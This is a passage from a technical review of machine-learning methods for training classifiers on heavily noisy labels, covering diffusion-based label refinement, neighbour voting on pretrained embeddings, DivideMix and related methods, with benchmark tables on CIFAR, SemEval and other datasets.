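Better evidence comes from a separate study, *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested DyGen on SemEval. The task in SemEval is to sort the relation between two things in a sentence into one of nine classes, with only 1,749 training examples. The study set the noise to 50 percent and used noisy labels to select the best model. JoCoR, one of the methods compared, trains two networks to agree and learns from the examples with small losses.

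| 50% noise | Ordinary training | NPC | JoCoR | DyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 65.1% | 57.7% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| Asymmetric | 41.0% | 42.6% | 44.9% | 53.2% |
| Instance-dependent | 59.8% | 54.2% | 71.1% | 71.4% |

NPC and DyGen corrected the same fine-tuned classifiers, and DyGen was 11 to 17 points more accurate. Agreement in the second stage contributed very little in the ablation, so most of this difference probably comes from the use of training dynamics. The lead is also large under instance-dependent noise, where the ablation at 20 and 40 percent showed almost no trend. However, JoCoR did equally well under symmetric and instance-dependent noise without an explicit prior.

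DyGen clearly outperformed JoCoR only under asymmetric noise, as the ablation would suggest. This noise moved half of each class's labels to the next class, so the true label was no more common than the wrong one. DyGen's accuracy was 53.2 percent, barely above the 50 percent of training labels that were correct, and it varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 5 points.

Neither study reports exact results for DyGen with artificial noise above 50 percent. Ye and colleagues do report its accuracy on SemEval with labels from language models that were wrong more than half the time, and it ranged from 40 to 61 percent. They found that DyGen did slightly worse than ordinary training with rule-based labels, even though far fewer of those labels were wrong.

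## Refining labels with diffusion models

NPC and DyGen use a Dirichlet model to turn a prediction into a posterior in a single pass, whereas a diffusion model produces a label through a series of small corrections. Diffusion models are best known for generating images. They learn to remove random noise from pictures, and can then make a new picture starting from pure noise. The same procedure can generate a label for a given input.

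### Generating a label from random numbers

Besides label noise, these methods involve Gaussian noise, which is random numbers from a normal distribution that they add on purpose to every label, right or wrong. Label diffusion works as follows:

1. Write a label as a list with 1 for its class and 0 for every other class. With the topics politics, business, science and technology, "science" is (0, 0, 1, 0).
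2. Shrink this list and add Gaussian noise, a little more at each step, until only Gaussian noise remains.
3. Train a network to estimate the Gaussian noise in the list from the list itself, the step number and the input x.
4. To classify a new input, start from random numbers, remove the estimated noise in stages, and choose the class with the highest value.

If y₀ is the starting label and e is a list of random numbers, the list at step t is

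yₜ = √aₜ × y₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × e

where aₜ falls from 1 towards 0. Suppose y₀ is "science", aₜ is 0.36 and e is (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, 0.9). Then yₜ is (0.40, −0.80, 0.76, 0.72), and science is barely ahead of technology. A network that estimates e exactly can subtract 0.8 × e and divide by 0.6 to recover "science".

At late steps, the list contains almost no trace of the label, so the network has to infer it from the input. It therefore learns which labels go with which inputs, including the wrong ones if y₀ is the recorded label. *Diffusion Disambiguation Models for Partial Label Learning* (2025) makes the same point about ambiguous labels. Whether removing Gaussian noise also removes label noise depends on the choice of y₀, which prior knowledge can inform.

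### Taking the label from a neighbour

In *Label-Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train the network to denoise a single label, y₀, which they draw at random at each training step from an image's recorded label and those of its ten nearest neighbours. If eight of these eleven labels are "cat", the network trains on "cat" about 73 percent of the time. The neighbourhood's mix of labels is the prior.

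The method finds neighbours using an encoder trained without the noisy labels. One version uses SimCLR, trained on the same images, and another uses CLIP, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. To classify a new image, the method starts from zeros instead of random numbers, so the same image always gets the same label. Ten steps are enough, and classification takes about twice as long as with an ordinary network.

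The tests on CIFAR-10 include two settings with very heavy label noise. The first changes 70 percent of the labels, always to the class that a classifier trained on clean labels ranks second. The second applies this noise at 35 percent and then adds uniform noise at 60 percent. If the two are independent, about 72 percent of the labels are wrong.

| Label noise on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Neighbour vote, CLIP | Label-retrieval diffusion, CLIP |
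|---|---|---|---|
| 35% to the second-ranked class | 78.1% | 91.8% | 96.5% |
| 70% to the second-ranked class | 42.0% | 30.7% | 44.6% |
| 35% to the second-ranked class, then 60% evenly spread | 64.3% | 57.0% | 87.2% |

The two heaviest settings have similar noise ratios, but accuracy is almost twice as high in the mixed setting. When 70 percent of labels move to the second-ranked class, a typical image is past its breakdown point. In the mixed setting, an average image keeps its true label about 28 percent of the time and gets the second-ranked class about 18 percent of the time. Ten neighbours are too few to show this difference reliably, but a network can combine evidence from thousands of images.

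On CIFAR-100 with 70 percent of labels moved to the second-ranked class, the method reached 74.6 percent accuracy, while ordinary training reached 39.3 percent. The second-ranked class probably varies more between similar images when there are 100 classes, so the errors are less concentrated.

Much of the benefit comes from CLIP rather than diffusion. On CIFAR-10 at 70 percent noise, an ordinary network with the same CLIP features and neighbour labels reached 43.3 percent, about one point below the diffusion model. Diffusion helped more on CIFAR-100, where the best linear classifier on CLIP features reached 62.8 percent.

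Chen, Zhang and colleagues say their method is less effective above 50 percent noise. With features from a classifier trained on the noisy labels, it had no advantage beyond 55 percent noise of the second-ranked kind. With SimCLR features, the advantage lasted until about 65 percent. They argue that datasets with more than half their labels wrong have little practical value, but their result of 87.2 percent in the mixed setting suggests this depends on the kind of error.

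### Modelling the likely error

Drawing labels from neighbours fails when the neighbours are mislabelled in the same way. In *Directional Label Diffusion Model for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to correct the labels first, then give the diffusion model an estimate of the likely error as well as the likely true label.

They make two altered copies of each image, one changed slightly and one changed strongly, and find the neighbours of each copy. This gives two distributions of labels, in which closer neighbours count for more. If the distributions differ markedly, the image is hard. Otherwise, the method compares their most common label with the recorded one. The result determines the starting label y₀ and the likely error yₙ:

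| Group | Starting label, y₀ | Likely error, yₙ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: neighbours agree with the recorded label | Recorded label | None (all zeros) |
| Noisy: neighbours favour another label | Neighbours' most common label | Recorded label |
| Hard: the two distributions differ | Average of the two distributions | Classes on which they differ, in proportion to the difference |

The forward process then moves from the truth towards the error while adding Gaussian noise:

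yₜ = y₀ + cₜ(yₙ − y₀) + dₜe

Both cₜ and dₜ rise from 0 to 1. Suppose a green car is labelled "frog" but most of its neighbours are labelled "automobile". When cₜ is 0.5, the list has 0.5 for automobile and 0.5 for frog, plus Gaussian noise. One network learns to estimate the shift from automobile to frog, and a second learns to estimate the Gaussian noise. Removing both leads back to "automobile". A new image has no recorded label, so the method starts from Gaussian noise alone and takes five steps.

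Hou and colleagues tested instance-dependent noise at rates up to 60 percent, giving wrong labels to the images that a network had found hardest to tell from another class. The supplement, *Directional Label Diffusion* (2025), adds symmetric noise at a stated rate of 80 percent. That experiment uses the settings of *DivideMix*, which redraws labels from all classes, including the correct one, so about 72 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels and 79 percent of the CIFAR-100 labels are wrong.

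| Dataset and noise | Label-retrieval diffusion | Directional diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% instance-dependent | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% instance-dependent | 57.2% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 73.6% | 76.8% |

The instance-dependent results use features from a large pretrained image model. With features from a smaller network, directional diffusion fell to 76.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and 55.7 percent on CIFAR-100. At 80 percent symmetric noise, a method that uses pretrained models without diffusion reached 95.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 72.1 percent on CIFAR-100, close to both diffusion methods. Diffusion alone offers little protection from heavy label noise, since CARD, an earlier label-diffusion model with no correction for wrong labels, reached only 62.9 and 21.2 percent.

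The advantage of the directional method is also less clear on real label errors. On Clothing1M, Hou and colleagues report 75.69 percent accuracy for their method and 74.46 percent for label retrieval. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues had already reached 75.70 percent with label retrieval, almost the same as the directional method, by replacing CLIP with features from a classifier trained on clothing images.

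A newer method, *Just Y-Prediction*, trains the network to predict the label directly instead of the Gaussian noise, and can classify in one step. It tracks how consistently each example conflicts with its recorded label during training, and uses this to separate clean, noisy and difficult examples.

### Several candidates instead of one guess

SiDyP, Ye and colleagues' method, corrects text classifiers trained on labels from language models. It has the same two stages as DyGen but changes the prior and the generative model.

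DyGen's prior favours a single label for each example, however close the neighbour vote. SiDyP keeps several candidates when the vote is uncertain. It uses DyGen's scores to set aside suspect examples, then takes votes from the rest. For SemEval, the set of sentences with nine possible relations, two thresholds determine which candidates remain:

- If one label has at least 90 percent of the vote, the example is certain and keeps only that label.
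- Otherwise, if the top two labels have at least 80 percent between them, SiDyP keeps those two and rescales their shares to add up to 1.
- If neither condition holds, it keeps every label in proportion to its share of the vote.

With ten neighbours, the votes might look like this:

| Votes | Candidates and weights |
|---|---|
| 9 science, 1 technology | Science 1 |
| 6 technology, 3 science, 1 business | Technology 0.67, science 0.33 |
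| 4 technology, 3 science, 2 business, 1 politics | Technology 0.4, science 0.3, business 0.2, politics 0.1 |

Like DyGen, SiDyP needs an estimate of the error rate. In the experiments with labels from Llama-3-70b, a language model from Meta, this estimate was always within about six percentage points of the true rate.

#### Reweighting the candidates

The generative model first trains only on the certain examples, for one to six epochs. After this warm-up, it predicts the label of each uncertain example several times per epoch. These predictions can differ because each starts from new random numbers. Whenever a prediction matches a candidate with weight w, SiDyP raises that weight by (1 − w)/β, where β is the number of predictions per epoch, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

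In the second row of the table, β = 4. If the model predicts science all four times, the weight of science rises from 0.33 to 0.43, 0.50, 0.56 and finally 0.60. In general, each match adds 1/β to the candidate's odds relative to all the others combined. The odds of a candidate that matches every prediction therefore rise by 1 per epoch, whatever the value of β.

SiDyP then draws one candidate according to the weights and treats it as the true label for that epoch. It also multiplies the example's loss by the weight of the chosen candidate. A candidate's average influence on training is therefore proportional to the square of its weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, science has 2.25 times as much influence as technology, although its weight is 1.5 times as large. The squared weights add up to 0.52, so this example counts for about half as much as a certain one.

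#### Diffusion on the simplex

The simplex is the set of all lists of probabilities that add up to 1. SiDyP uses the diffusion method from *TESS* (2023), a text generator that applies diffusion to scores for every word in its vocabulary. *TESS 2* (2025) uses the same representation in a larger language model.

SiDyP represents a label as a list of numbers, with k for the label's own class and −k for every other class, where k is fixed. With k = 5, "science" is (−5, −5, 5, −5) if it is the third of four classes. The method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of k to this list. The softmax function can convert the result into probabilities.

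The network predicts the true label directly and is trained with the usual classification loss, whereas the image methods above estimate Gaussian noise. To classify, it starts from random numbers and predicts a label. SiDyP then writes the most probable class as a new list of k and −k, adds slightly less Gaussian noise than before, and runs the network again. The network also receives the noisy label or prediction and the training dynamics at every step, so it can revise an early prediction.

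### What each change contributes

Ye and colleagues tested the two changes on SemEval, with labels from Llama-3-70b. About 49 percent of these labels were wrong. Zero-shot means that the prompt contained no worked examples, and few-shot means that it did. The fixed prior gives each example one label throughout training. These are average accuracies over five runs:

| Prior | Generative model | Zero-shot labels | Few-shot labels |
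|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Dirichlet | 60.86% | 60.79% |
| Fixed | Simplex diffusion | 62.73% | 63.26% |
| Weighted candidates | Gaussian diffusion | 54.53% | 57.36% |
| Weighted candidates | Simplex diffusion (SiDyP) | 64.26% | 64.79% |

The first row matches DyGen's scores exactly. Replacing the Dirichlet model with simplex diffusion added 1.9 points for zero-shot labels, and weighted candidates added another 1.5. The test set has only 600 sentences, so 1.5 points is about nine sentences. There is no result for weighted candidates with the Dirichlet model, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also improve DyGen.

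The largest difference is between the two kinds of diffusion. With the same candidates and zero-shot labels, the Gaussian model was almost ten points less accurate than the simplex model and six points less accurate than DyGen. With few-shot labels, the gaps were about seven and three points. Ye and colleagues attribute the simplex model's success to its use of valid probability distributions at every step. But on images, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that replacing Gaussian noise with a process that stays on the simplex lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on both CIFAR datasets at 70 percent noise. SiDyP's advantage may therefore come partly from predicting labels directly, if the Gaussian model in the comparison estimated the noise instead, as is usual.

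The paper also reports that SiDyP's candidates are correct 9.5 points more often than the fixed prior, on average across datasets and threshold settings. That figure may overstate the improvement, because one of the two ways of counting accepts an uncertain example as correct if the true label is anywhere on its list, so a list of every class would always be counted as correct.

Reweighting corrected about 17 percent of the uncertain examples whose lists contained the true label. The paper doesn't report how many correct leading candidates reweighting replaced with wrong ones.

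### Tests with several language models

Ye and colleagues repeated the SemEval experiment with labels from four more language models. The table compares the accuracy of each labelling model on the test sentences with that of BERT classifiers trained on its labels. (The paper heads its figures for the training labels "noise ratio", but they evidently give the share that is correct.)

| Labelling model | Wrong training labels | Labelling model | Uncorrected classifier | DyGen | SiDyP |
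|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70b, zero-shot | 49% | 47.50% | 51.59% | 60.86% | 64.26% |
| Llama-3-70b, few-shot | 49% | 48.50% | 50.46% | 60.79% | 64.79% |
| Llama-3.1-70b, zero-shot | 43% | 52.66% | 60.26% | 68.53% | 71.66% |
| Llama-3.1-70b, few-shot | 43% | 55.16% | 57.70% | 64.53% | 67.43% |
| Llama-3.1-405b, zero-shot | 42% | 55.16% | 54.76% | 59.69% | 62.76% |
| Llama-3.1-405b, few-shot | 44% | 52.16% | 53.96% | 51.69% | 60.46% |
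| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 39% | 56.50% | 58.63% | 62.63% | 66.86% |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 39% | 57.66% | 61.56% | 64.03% | 68.83% |
| Mixtral-8x22b, zero-shot | 55% | 42.66% | 49.29% | 50.63% | 57.96% |
| Mixtral-8x22b, few-shot | 56% | 40.83% | 46.33% | 40.23% | 50.66% |

SiDyP was the most accurate method in every row. With zero-shot Mixtral labels, it reached 57.96 percent accuracy, even though most of its training labels were wrong and Mixtral itself was right on only 42.66 percent of the test sentences. A classifier can therefore become considerably more accurate than the model that labelled its data, because it combines labels from many similar sentences.

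Correction can also lower performance. With few-shot labels from Mixtral, DyGen reached 40.23 percent, compared with 46.33 percent for the uncorrected classifier. With few-shot labels from Llama-3.1-405b, it was about two points worse than no correction. In both cases, the neighbours may have shared the same wrong label, which DyGen would have treated as the likely truth. SiDyP starts from the same scores but can keep the true label as a second candidate.

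The noise ratio alone doesn't predict the result. The zero-shot labels from Llama-3.1-70b and Llama-3.1-405b contained almost the same share of errors, but SiDyP was nine points more accurate with the smaller model's labels. The larger model's mistakes were probably more consistent, which would have made them harder to distinguish from a correct pattern.

On 20newsgroup, every classifier was less accurate than the model that supplied its labels. Llama-3-70b classified 74.04 percent of the test posts correctly, compared with 71.20 percent for the uncorrected classifier, 71.42 percent for DyGen and 72.66 percent for SiDyP. This may be partly because the BERT classifiers read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each post. On such a task, the reason to train a classifier is that it costs less to run than the language model.

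### When a model learns from its own guesses

SiDyP's reweighting creates a loop in which the model's predictions change the weights, and the weights determine which labels it trains on next. This can lead to self-confirmation, where the model becomes more and more confident in an early wrong prediction.

The zero-shot SemEval model trained for ten epochs, including two for warm-up. Under the rule for the odds, the odds of a candidate that wins every prediction in the other eight epochs rise by 8. Its weight then ends at 0.89 if it started at one third, and at 0.91 if it started at two thirds. Consistent predictions can therefore almost erase the neighbours' original preference, whether or not the predictions are right.

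SiDyP limits this risk by making the model learn from the certain examples before it can influence the rest, and by letting it strengthen only labels that already have some support among the neighbours. Like DyGen, SiDyP also trains several copies of the model and penalises disagreement between them. But these safeguards all depend on the certain examples being mostly correct. If nine out of ten neighbours share the same wrong label, SiDyP treats that label as certain, uses it during the warm-up and never reweights it.

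#### Evidence from image generators

Research on image generators shows self-confirmation more clearly. These models generate an image to match a given label, the reverse of what a classifier does, but the same problem arises when they correct their labels during training.

In *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (Chen, Dobbie and colleagues, 2025), each training image starts with a blank label instead of its noisy one. A small extra network learns to predict the noisy label, and a running average of its predictions becomes the image's new label. The new labels must stop changing before the network starts memorising individual errors.

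On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent symmetric noise, this made the generated images worse. The class-wise Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real images of the same class, rose from 30.5 without correction to 37.1 with the self-refined labels. When Chen, Dobbie and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to those labels during training, the distance fell to 10.6, almost as low as the 10.2 for clean labels.

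The label is almost intact when the image is mostly Gaussian noise. As the image becomes clear, the label becomes almost random, so the network has to predict the class from the image and can't just copy its earlier guess. This probably weakens the loop, although the experiment measures only the final images.

The improvement over no correction is largest at 40 percent label noise and shrinks at higher ratios:

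| Symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 | No correction | Correction with a transition matrix | Self-refined labels with added Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.2 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 40% | 30.5 | 15.9 | 10.6 |
| 60% | 51.7 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| 80% | 79.4 | 79.0 | 68.4 |

At 80 percent noise, the best distance is still more than six times the distance with clean labels. Correction with an estimated transition matrix is almost useless at this level, and on CIFAR-100 it often collapsed during training under heavy noise.

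*DELTA* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses the image generator as a classifier. The generator restores a noised image under each possible label, and the label that gives the best restoration gets the highest probability. A slowly changing copy of the model makes these estimates, which smooths out sudden changes. A correction term also discourages the model from memorising wrong labels.

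With 40 percent label noise on CIFAR-10, a simpler version of DELTA that trained the generator directly on the noisy labels improved at first and then got worse, while DELTA kept improving and then levelled off. Under symmetric noise, DELTA's final accuracy was 88.6 percent, compared with 80.2 percent for the simpler version. The paper doesn't test higher noise rates.

Wu and colleagues also prove that their training objective recovers the correct image distribution for each class if the estimated label probabilities are correct. They argue that repeated updates bring the estimates closer to the truth, but their proof assumes this. The theory also assumes that errors depend only on the true class, so it doesn't cover groups of similar images that share the same wrong label.

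Another way to avoid the loop is to leave the trained generator unchanged. *Guiding Noisy Label Conditional Diffusion Models with Score-based Discriminator Correction* (2025) trains a separate network to steer the generator while it produces an image. The image's class is usually unstable only in the early and middle steps of generation, so the correction can stop after that.

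## Prior knowledge from pretrained models and unlabelled data

Methods that correct labels using only the noisy data risk reinforcing their own errors. Knowledge from another source reduces this risk. It can come from a model pretrained on other images or text, from the inputs without their labels, or from generated images whose content is known in advance. These sources also introduce errors, but usually not the same ones as the labels.

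### A linear classifier on frozen features

The simplest method keeps a pretrained network's weights fixed ("frozen") and uses the network to convert each image into a list of features. It then trains a linear classifier on these features and the noisy labels. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.

A linear classifier trained on a pretrained model's features has too few weights to memorise a large dataset. Meta's DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabelled images, produces 1,024 features per image in its Large version. With ten classes, a linear classifier on these features has about 10,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. A linear classifier can generally fit any set of labels if there are no more examples than features, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. To fit that many, it has to rely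 on patterns that many images share, where evenly spread label errors largely cancel out.

Zhu and colleagues compared four kinds of features on datasets including CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of the CIFAR datasets labelled by crowd workers. About 40 percent of the labels are wrong in both sets shown here.

| Features | CIFAR-10, clean labels | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric noise | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N |
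|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.4% | 26.7% | 38.4% | 16.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 90.2% | 82.0% | 85.3% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR images without labels | 92.5% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| DINOv2 | 99.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 83.2% |

At 80 percent noise, Yuan and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained from scratch, never exceeded 37 percent accuracy. The linear classifier on raw pixels loses little accuracy when the labels contain human errors, but it is poor even with clean labels, so most of the benefit comes from the features. The features that work best with clean labels are not always the best near the breakdown point. At 85 percent noise, DINOv2 features gave 76.9 percent accuracy, while features from the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR images gave 83.9 percent.

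#### Fine-tuning can undo the benefit

Fine-tuning trains the whole pretrained network on the new labels, which gives it enough capacity to memorise them. Zhu and colleagues first trained the linear classifier, then fine-tuned everything:

| Features and labels | Linear classifier only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, clean CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, CIFAR-10N | 85.3% | 71.9% |
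| Small DINOv2, clean CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| Small DINOv2, CIFAR-10N | 91.1% | 67.4% |

Fine-tuning helped when labels were clean but did considerable harm when they were noisy. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in satellite images. Fine-tuning always beat frozen features with clean labels, but on one of the two datasets, noisy labels erased this advantage for two of the three models.

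Limiting what fine-tuning can change is a compromise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that training only a small number of added weights generally resists 20 to 60 percent label noise better than full fine-tuning, because it leaves less capacity to memorise.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and flagged the examples whose ten nearest neighbours mostly had another label. With 58 percent of the labels wrong, this neighbour vote flagged 85 percent of the examples after two epochs but only 25 percent after 40. By then the network had fitted nearly all the wrong labels and moved the mislabelled images among the images of their recorded class.

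Their own method, the label-swap audit, can still find many of these errors. It uses the gradient of each example's loss, which shows how training on that example would change each weight. Fitting a label makes the gradient small, but a small gradient can have the same pattern as a large one. The audit works as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of each entry in an example's gradient and divide by their total, so that only the pattern remains.
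2. Average the patterns of all examples with the same recorded label.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern.
4. Recompute the gradient as if the example belonged to that class, and flag the example if it fits there better than under its recorded label.

With 58 percent of the labels wrong, the audit flagged 55 percent of the examples after 40 epochs. The audit works less well when people confuse similar classes. On CIFAR-100N, it found 28 percent of the errors within a group of related classes, compared with 54 percent of the errors between groups.

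### Neighbour votes on pretrained embeddings

A linear classifier loses its protection when the dataset is small. With 500 images and 1,024 features, it can memorise every label. WANN, the method of Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024), in *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, uses a neighbour vote on DINOv2 embeddings instead:

1. For each training image, find the smallest number of neighbours, from 11 to 51, whose vote agrees with its recorded label. The label's weight is 1 divided by this number, or 1/51 if no vote agrees.
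2. For a new image, find the closest training image and consult as many neighbours as that image needed.
3. Add up the weights of the neighbours' labels and choose the class with the highest total.

Suppose a new image has eleven neighbours. Six are labelled "dog", with a weight of 1/51 each, and five are labelled "cat", with a weight of 1/11 each. The totals are 0.12 for dog and 0.45 for cat, so cat wins although it has fewer votes.

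Di Salvo and colleagues compared WANN with linear classifiers on the same embeddings at 60 percent symmetric noise. DermaMNIST contains skin images in seven classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Linear classifier, standard loss | Linear classifier, best noise-resistant loss | WANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 68.4% | 85.3% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 81.2% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| DermaMNIST | 7,007 | 60.2% | 67.2% | 70.0% |

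WANN reaches 93 percent accuracy when trained on the smallest set, which has only about 20 correct labels per class. Its advantage shrinks as the training set grows. When trained on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10N, with 40 percent of the labels wrong, WANN reaches 97.2 percent accuracy, while a linear classifier with a noise-resistant loss reaches 98.3 percent.

Like other neighbour-voting methods, WANN fails when similar images have the same wrong label, and it gives those labels a high weight because they agree. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) gives the example of a deer labelled "dog" whose closest neighbours are also labelled "dog". Its method uses 100 neighbours instead of 10, because those further away may have the correct label. This can help only if the group of mislabelled images is small.

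### Models that connect images and text

CLIP can classify an image without labelled examples by comparing the image's embedding with the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a new task by replacing part of the phrase with trainable numbers and leaving the model itself unchanged.

*TecoPrompt* (Shao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to correct wrong labels during prompt learning. After each epoch, it assigns the training images to classes by their similarity to the class phrases, giving every class the same total share. If an image's assigned class differs from its recorded label and stays the same for eight epochs with high confidence, the assigned class replaces the label.

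In OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog photographs, half of the 592 training labels were wrong. TecoPrompt changed 234 labels. It corrected 222 wrong labels, replaced 6 wrong labels with other wrong labels, and made 6 correct labels wrong. This left 80 wrong labels, or 14 percent of the total.

The method also kept much of its accuracy at 75 percent noise, with 16 training images per class:

| Dataset | Ordinary prompt learning, symmetric | TecoPrompt, symmetric | Ordinary prompt learning, pair noise | TecoPrompt, pair noise |
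|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 24.6% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 75.3% |
| Flowers102 | 37.2% | 82.3% | 12.6% | 66.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 26.7% | 52.1% | 17.4% | 33.7% |

Pair noise of 75 percent is well past the breakdown point, so TecoPrompt's correct answers must come largely from CLIP. Shao and colleagues don't report CLIP's accuracy without any training labels, which would show whether labels this noisy are worth using. TecoPrompt also relies on prior knowledge when it requires every class to receive an equal share of the examples. That assumption holds for these training sets, but often not for data collected in practice.

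Multimodal language models are useful for finding label errors, but not reliable enough to correct them alone. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) examined ImageNet photographs whose new annotations disagreed with their original labels. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, annotators replaced the label with GPT-4o's answer or added the answer to it.

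### Keeping the images and dropping suspect labels

Unlabelled data can also supply prior knowledge. Semi-supervised learning trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together, so a method can drop labels that look wrong and still learn from the images. *DivideMix* is the best-known method of this kind:

1. Train two networks on all the noisy labels for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, or 30 on CIFAR-100.
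2. Fit two bell curves to each network's losses, one for low losses and one for high. The probability that an example belongs to the low curve, w, serves as the probability that its label is correct.
3. Keep the labels of examples with w of at least 0.5 and drop the others. As in co-teaching, each network trains on the split that the other one produced.
4. For an example that keeps its label, combine the label with the network's prediction, giving the label a weight of w and the prediction a weight of 1 − w.
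5. For an example without a label, average both networks' predictions over two altered copies of the image.
6. Sharpen the resulting probabilities by squaring them and rescaling them to add up to 1.
7. Blend random pairs of images and their probabilities, then train on the blends.

Suppose an image has the label "dog", w is 0.8, and the network predicts dog with probability 0.3 and cat with 0.7. Step 4 gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 for dog and 0.14 for cat. Sharpening raises the probability of dog to 0.97. If the label had been discarded and the two networks' average probability for cat were 0.6, sharpening would raise it to 0.69.

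At a stated 80 percent symmetric noise, DivideMix averaged 92.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 59.6 percent on CIFAR-100 over the last ten epochs. At a stated 90 percent, it averaged 75.4 and 31.0 percent. On CIFAR-10, the true noise ratios for these two settings were 72 and 81 percent.

Methods that use pretrained features have since overtaken these results. The linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 95.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent of the labels actually wrong. On CIFAR-100 at a stated noise rate of 80 percent, Hou and colleagues' directional diffusion reached 76.8 percent with pretrained features. Pretrained features also gave better results on human labelling errors. Zhu and colleagues list DivideMix at 92.6 percent on CIFAR-10N and 71.1 percent on CIFAR-100N, and their linear classifier at 95.7 and 83.2 percent. These comparisons don't show that a linear classifier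 is a better algorithm, because DivideMix learned from 50,000 images and DINOv2 from 142 million.

Training from scratch also remains competitive when there are few classes. ProMix, a later method, reached 96.3 percent on CIFAR-10N, slightly more than the linear classifier, but only 73.8 percent on CIFAR-100N.

### Whether to discard a doubtful label

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise*, take the opposite approach and reuse the noisy labels. They use ten trusted labels per class to estimate a weight and a new label for each noisy example. On CIFAR-100, this gave 80.2 percent accuracy at 40 percent noise. At 80 percent noise, it gave 75.5 percent, compared with a previous best of 48.2 percent.

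DivideMix later scored 59.6 percent, 16 points lower than the earlier method. That method had 1,000 trusted labels to learn from, and its advantage may come mainly from those, so the gap doesn't show whether reusing labels is better.

The formula for the weight of a single label shows that the value of suspect labels depends on the number of classes as well as the error rate. Suppose a method has set aside a group of suspect examples, and 90 percent of their labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over ten classes, these labels provide no information, so dropping them loses nothing. With 100 classes and the same even spread, each label still multiplies the odds of the class it names by 11, so dropping it discards useful evidence.

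The suspect labels are even more informative under pair noise, because anyone who knows which classes the errors swap can relabel the whole group with 90 percent accuracy. Reusing labels therefore requires some knowledge of the errors, which trusted examples can provide.

Training on a few correct labels can also produce better models than training on many noisy ones. In the satellite study's dataset for mapping burned land, models trained with clean labels on a quarter of the images always beat models trained with noisy labels on all of them.

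### Generated images as trusted references

Text-to-image models provide examples with known labels at little cost. A picture generated from the prompt "a photo of a cat" almost certainly shows a cat, though it may look unlike the cats in the training set. Li, Mao and Matsui (2025), in *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images*, therefore use generated images only for comparison:

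1. Generate 100 images for each class.
2. Train a classifier on the real images and their noisy labels.
3. Use that classifier's internal features to compute the average position of each class's generated images.
4. For each real image and class, average the similarity to that position with the classifier's own probability.
5. If the highest of these scores is at least 0.6, give the image that class. Otherwise, keep the recorded label.

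For example, an image labelled "dog" might have similarities of 0.9 to the generated cats and 0.6 to the generated dogs, while the classifier gives 0.4 for cat and 0.55 for dog. The scores are 0.65 for cat and 0.575 for dog, so the label changes to cat.

The method helped most when the noise changed labels to the class that a classifier trained on clean labels ranks second. With 70 percent of CIFAR-10 labels changed in this way, relabelling raised accuracy from 40.3 to 54.1 percent for ordinary training and from 41.8 to 71.6 percent for label-retrieval diffusion with CLIP features. The generated images add information that is missing from such noisy labels.

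The gains on CIFAR-100 are less convincing. At 70 percent noise, relabelling raised the accuracy of label-retrieval diffusion from 56.2 to 66.9 percent, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues had reported 74.6 percent without generated images. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 20.7 to 44.8 percent. The noise there was artificial, with 60 percent of the labels moved to one other class, although the abstract describes the gain as being under "real-world noise conditions".

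Removing the threshold of 0.6 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.4 to 43.7 percent, slightly below the 44.4 percent of ordinary training. Li, Mao and Matsui chose the threshold by trying different values, and someone without clean test labels would have no direct way to do that.

### Learning from a weaker model

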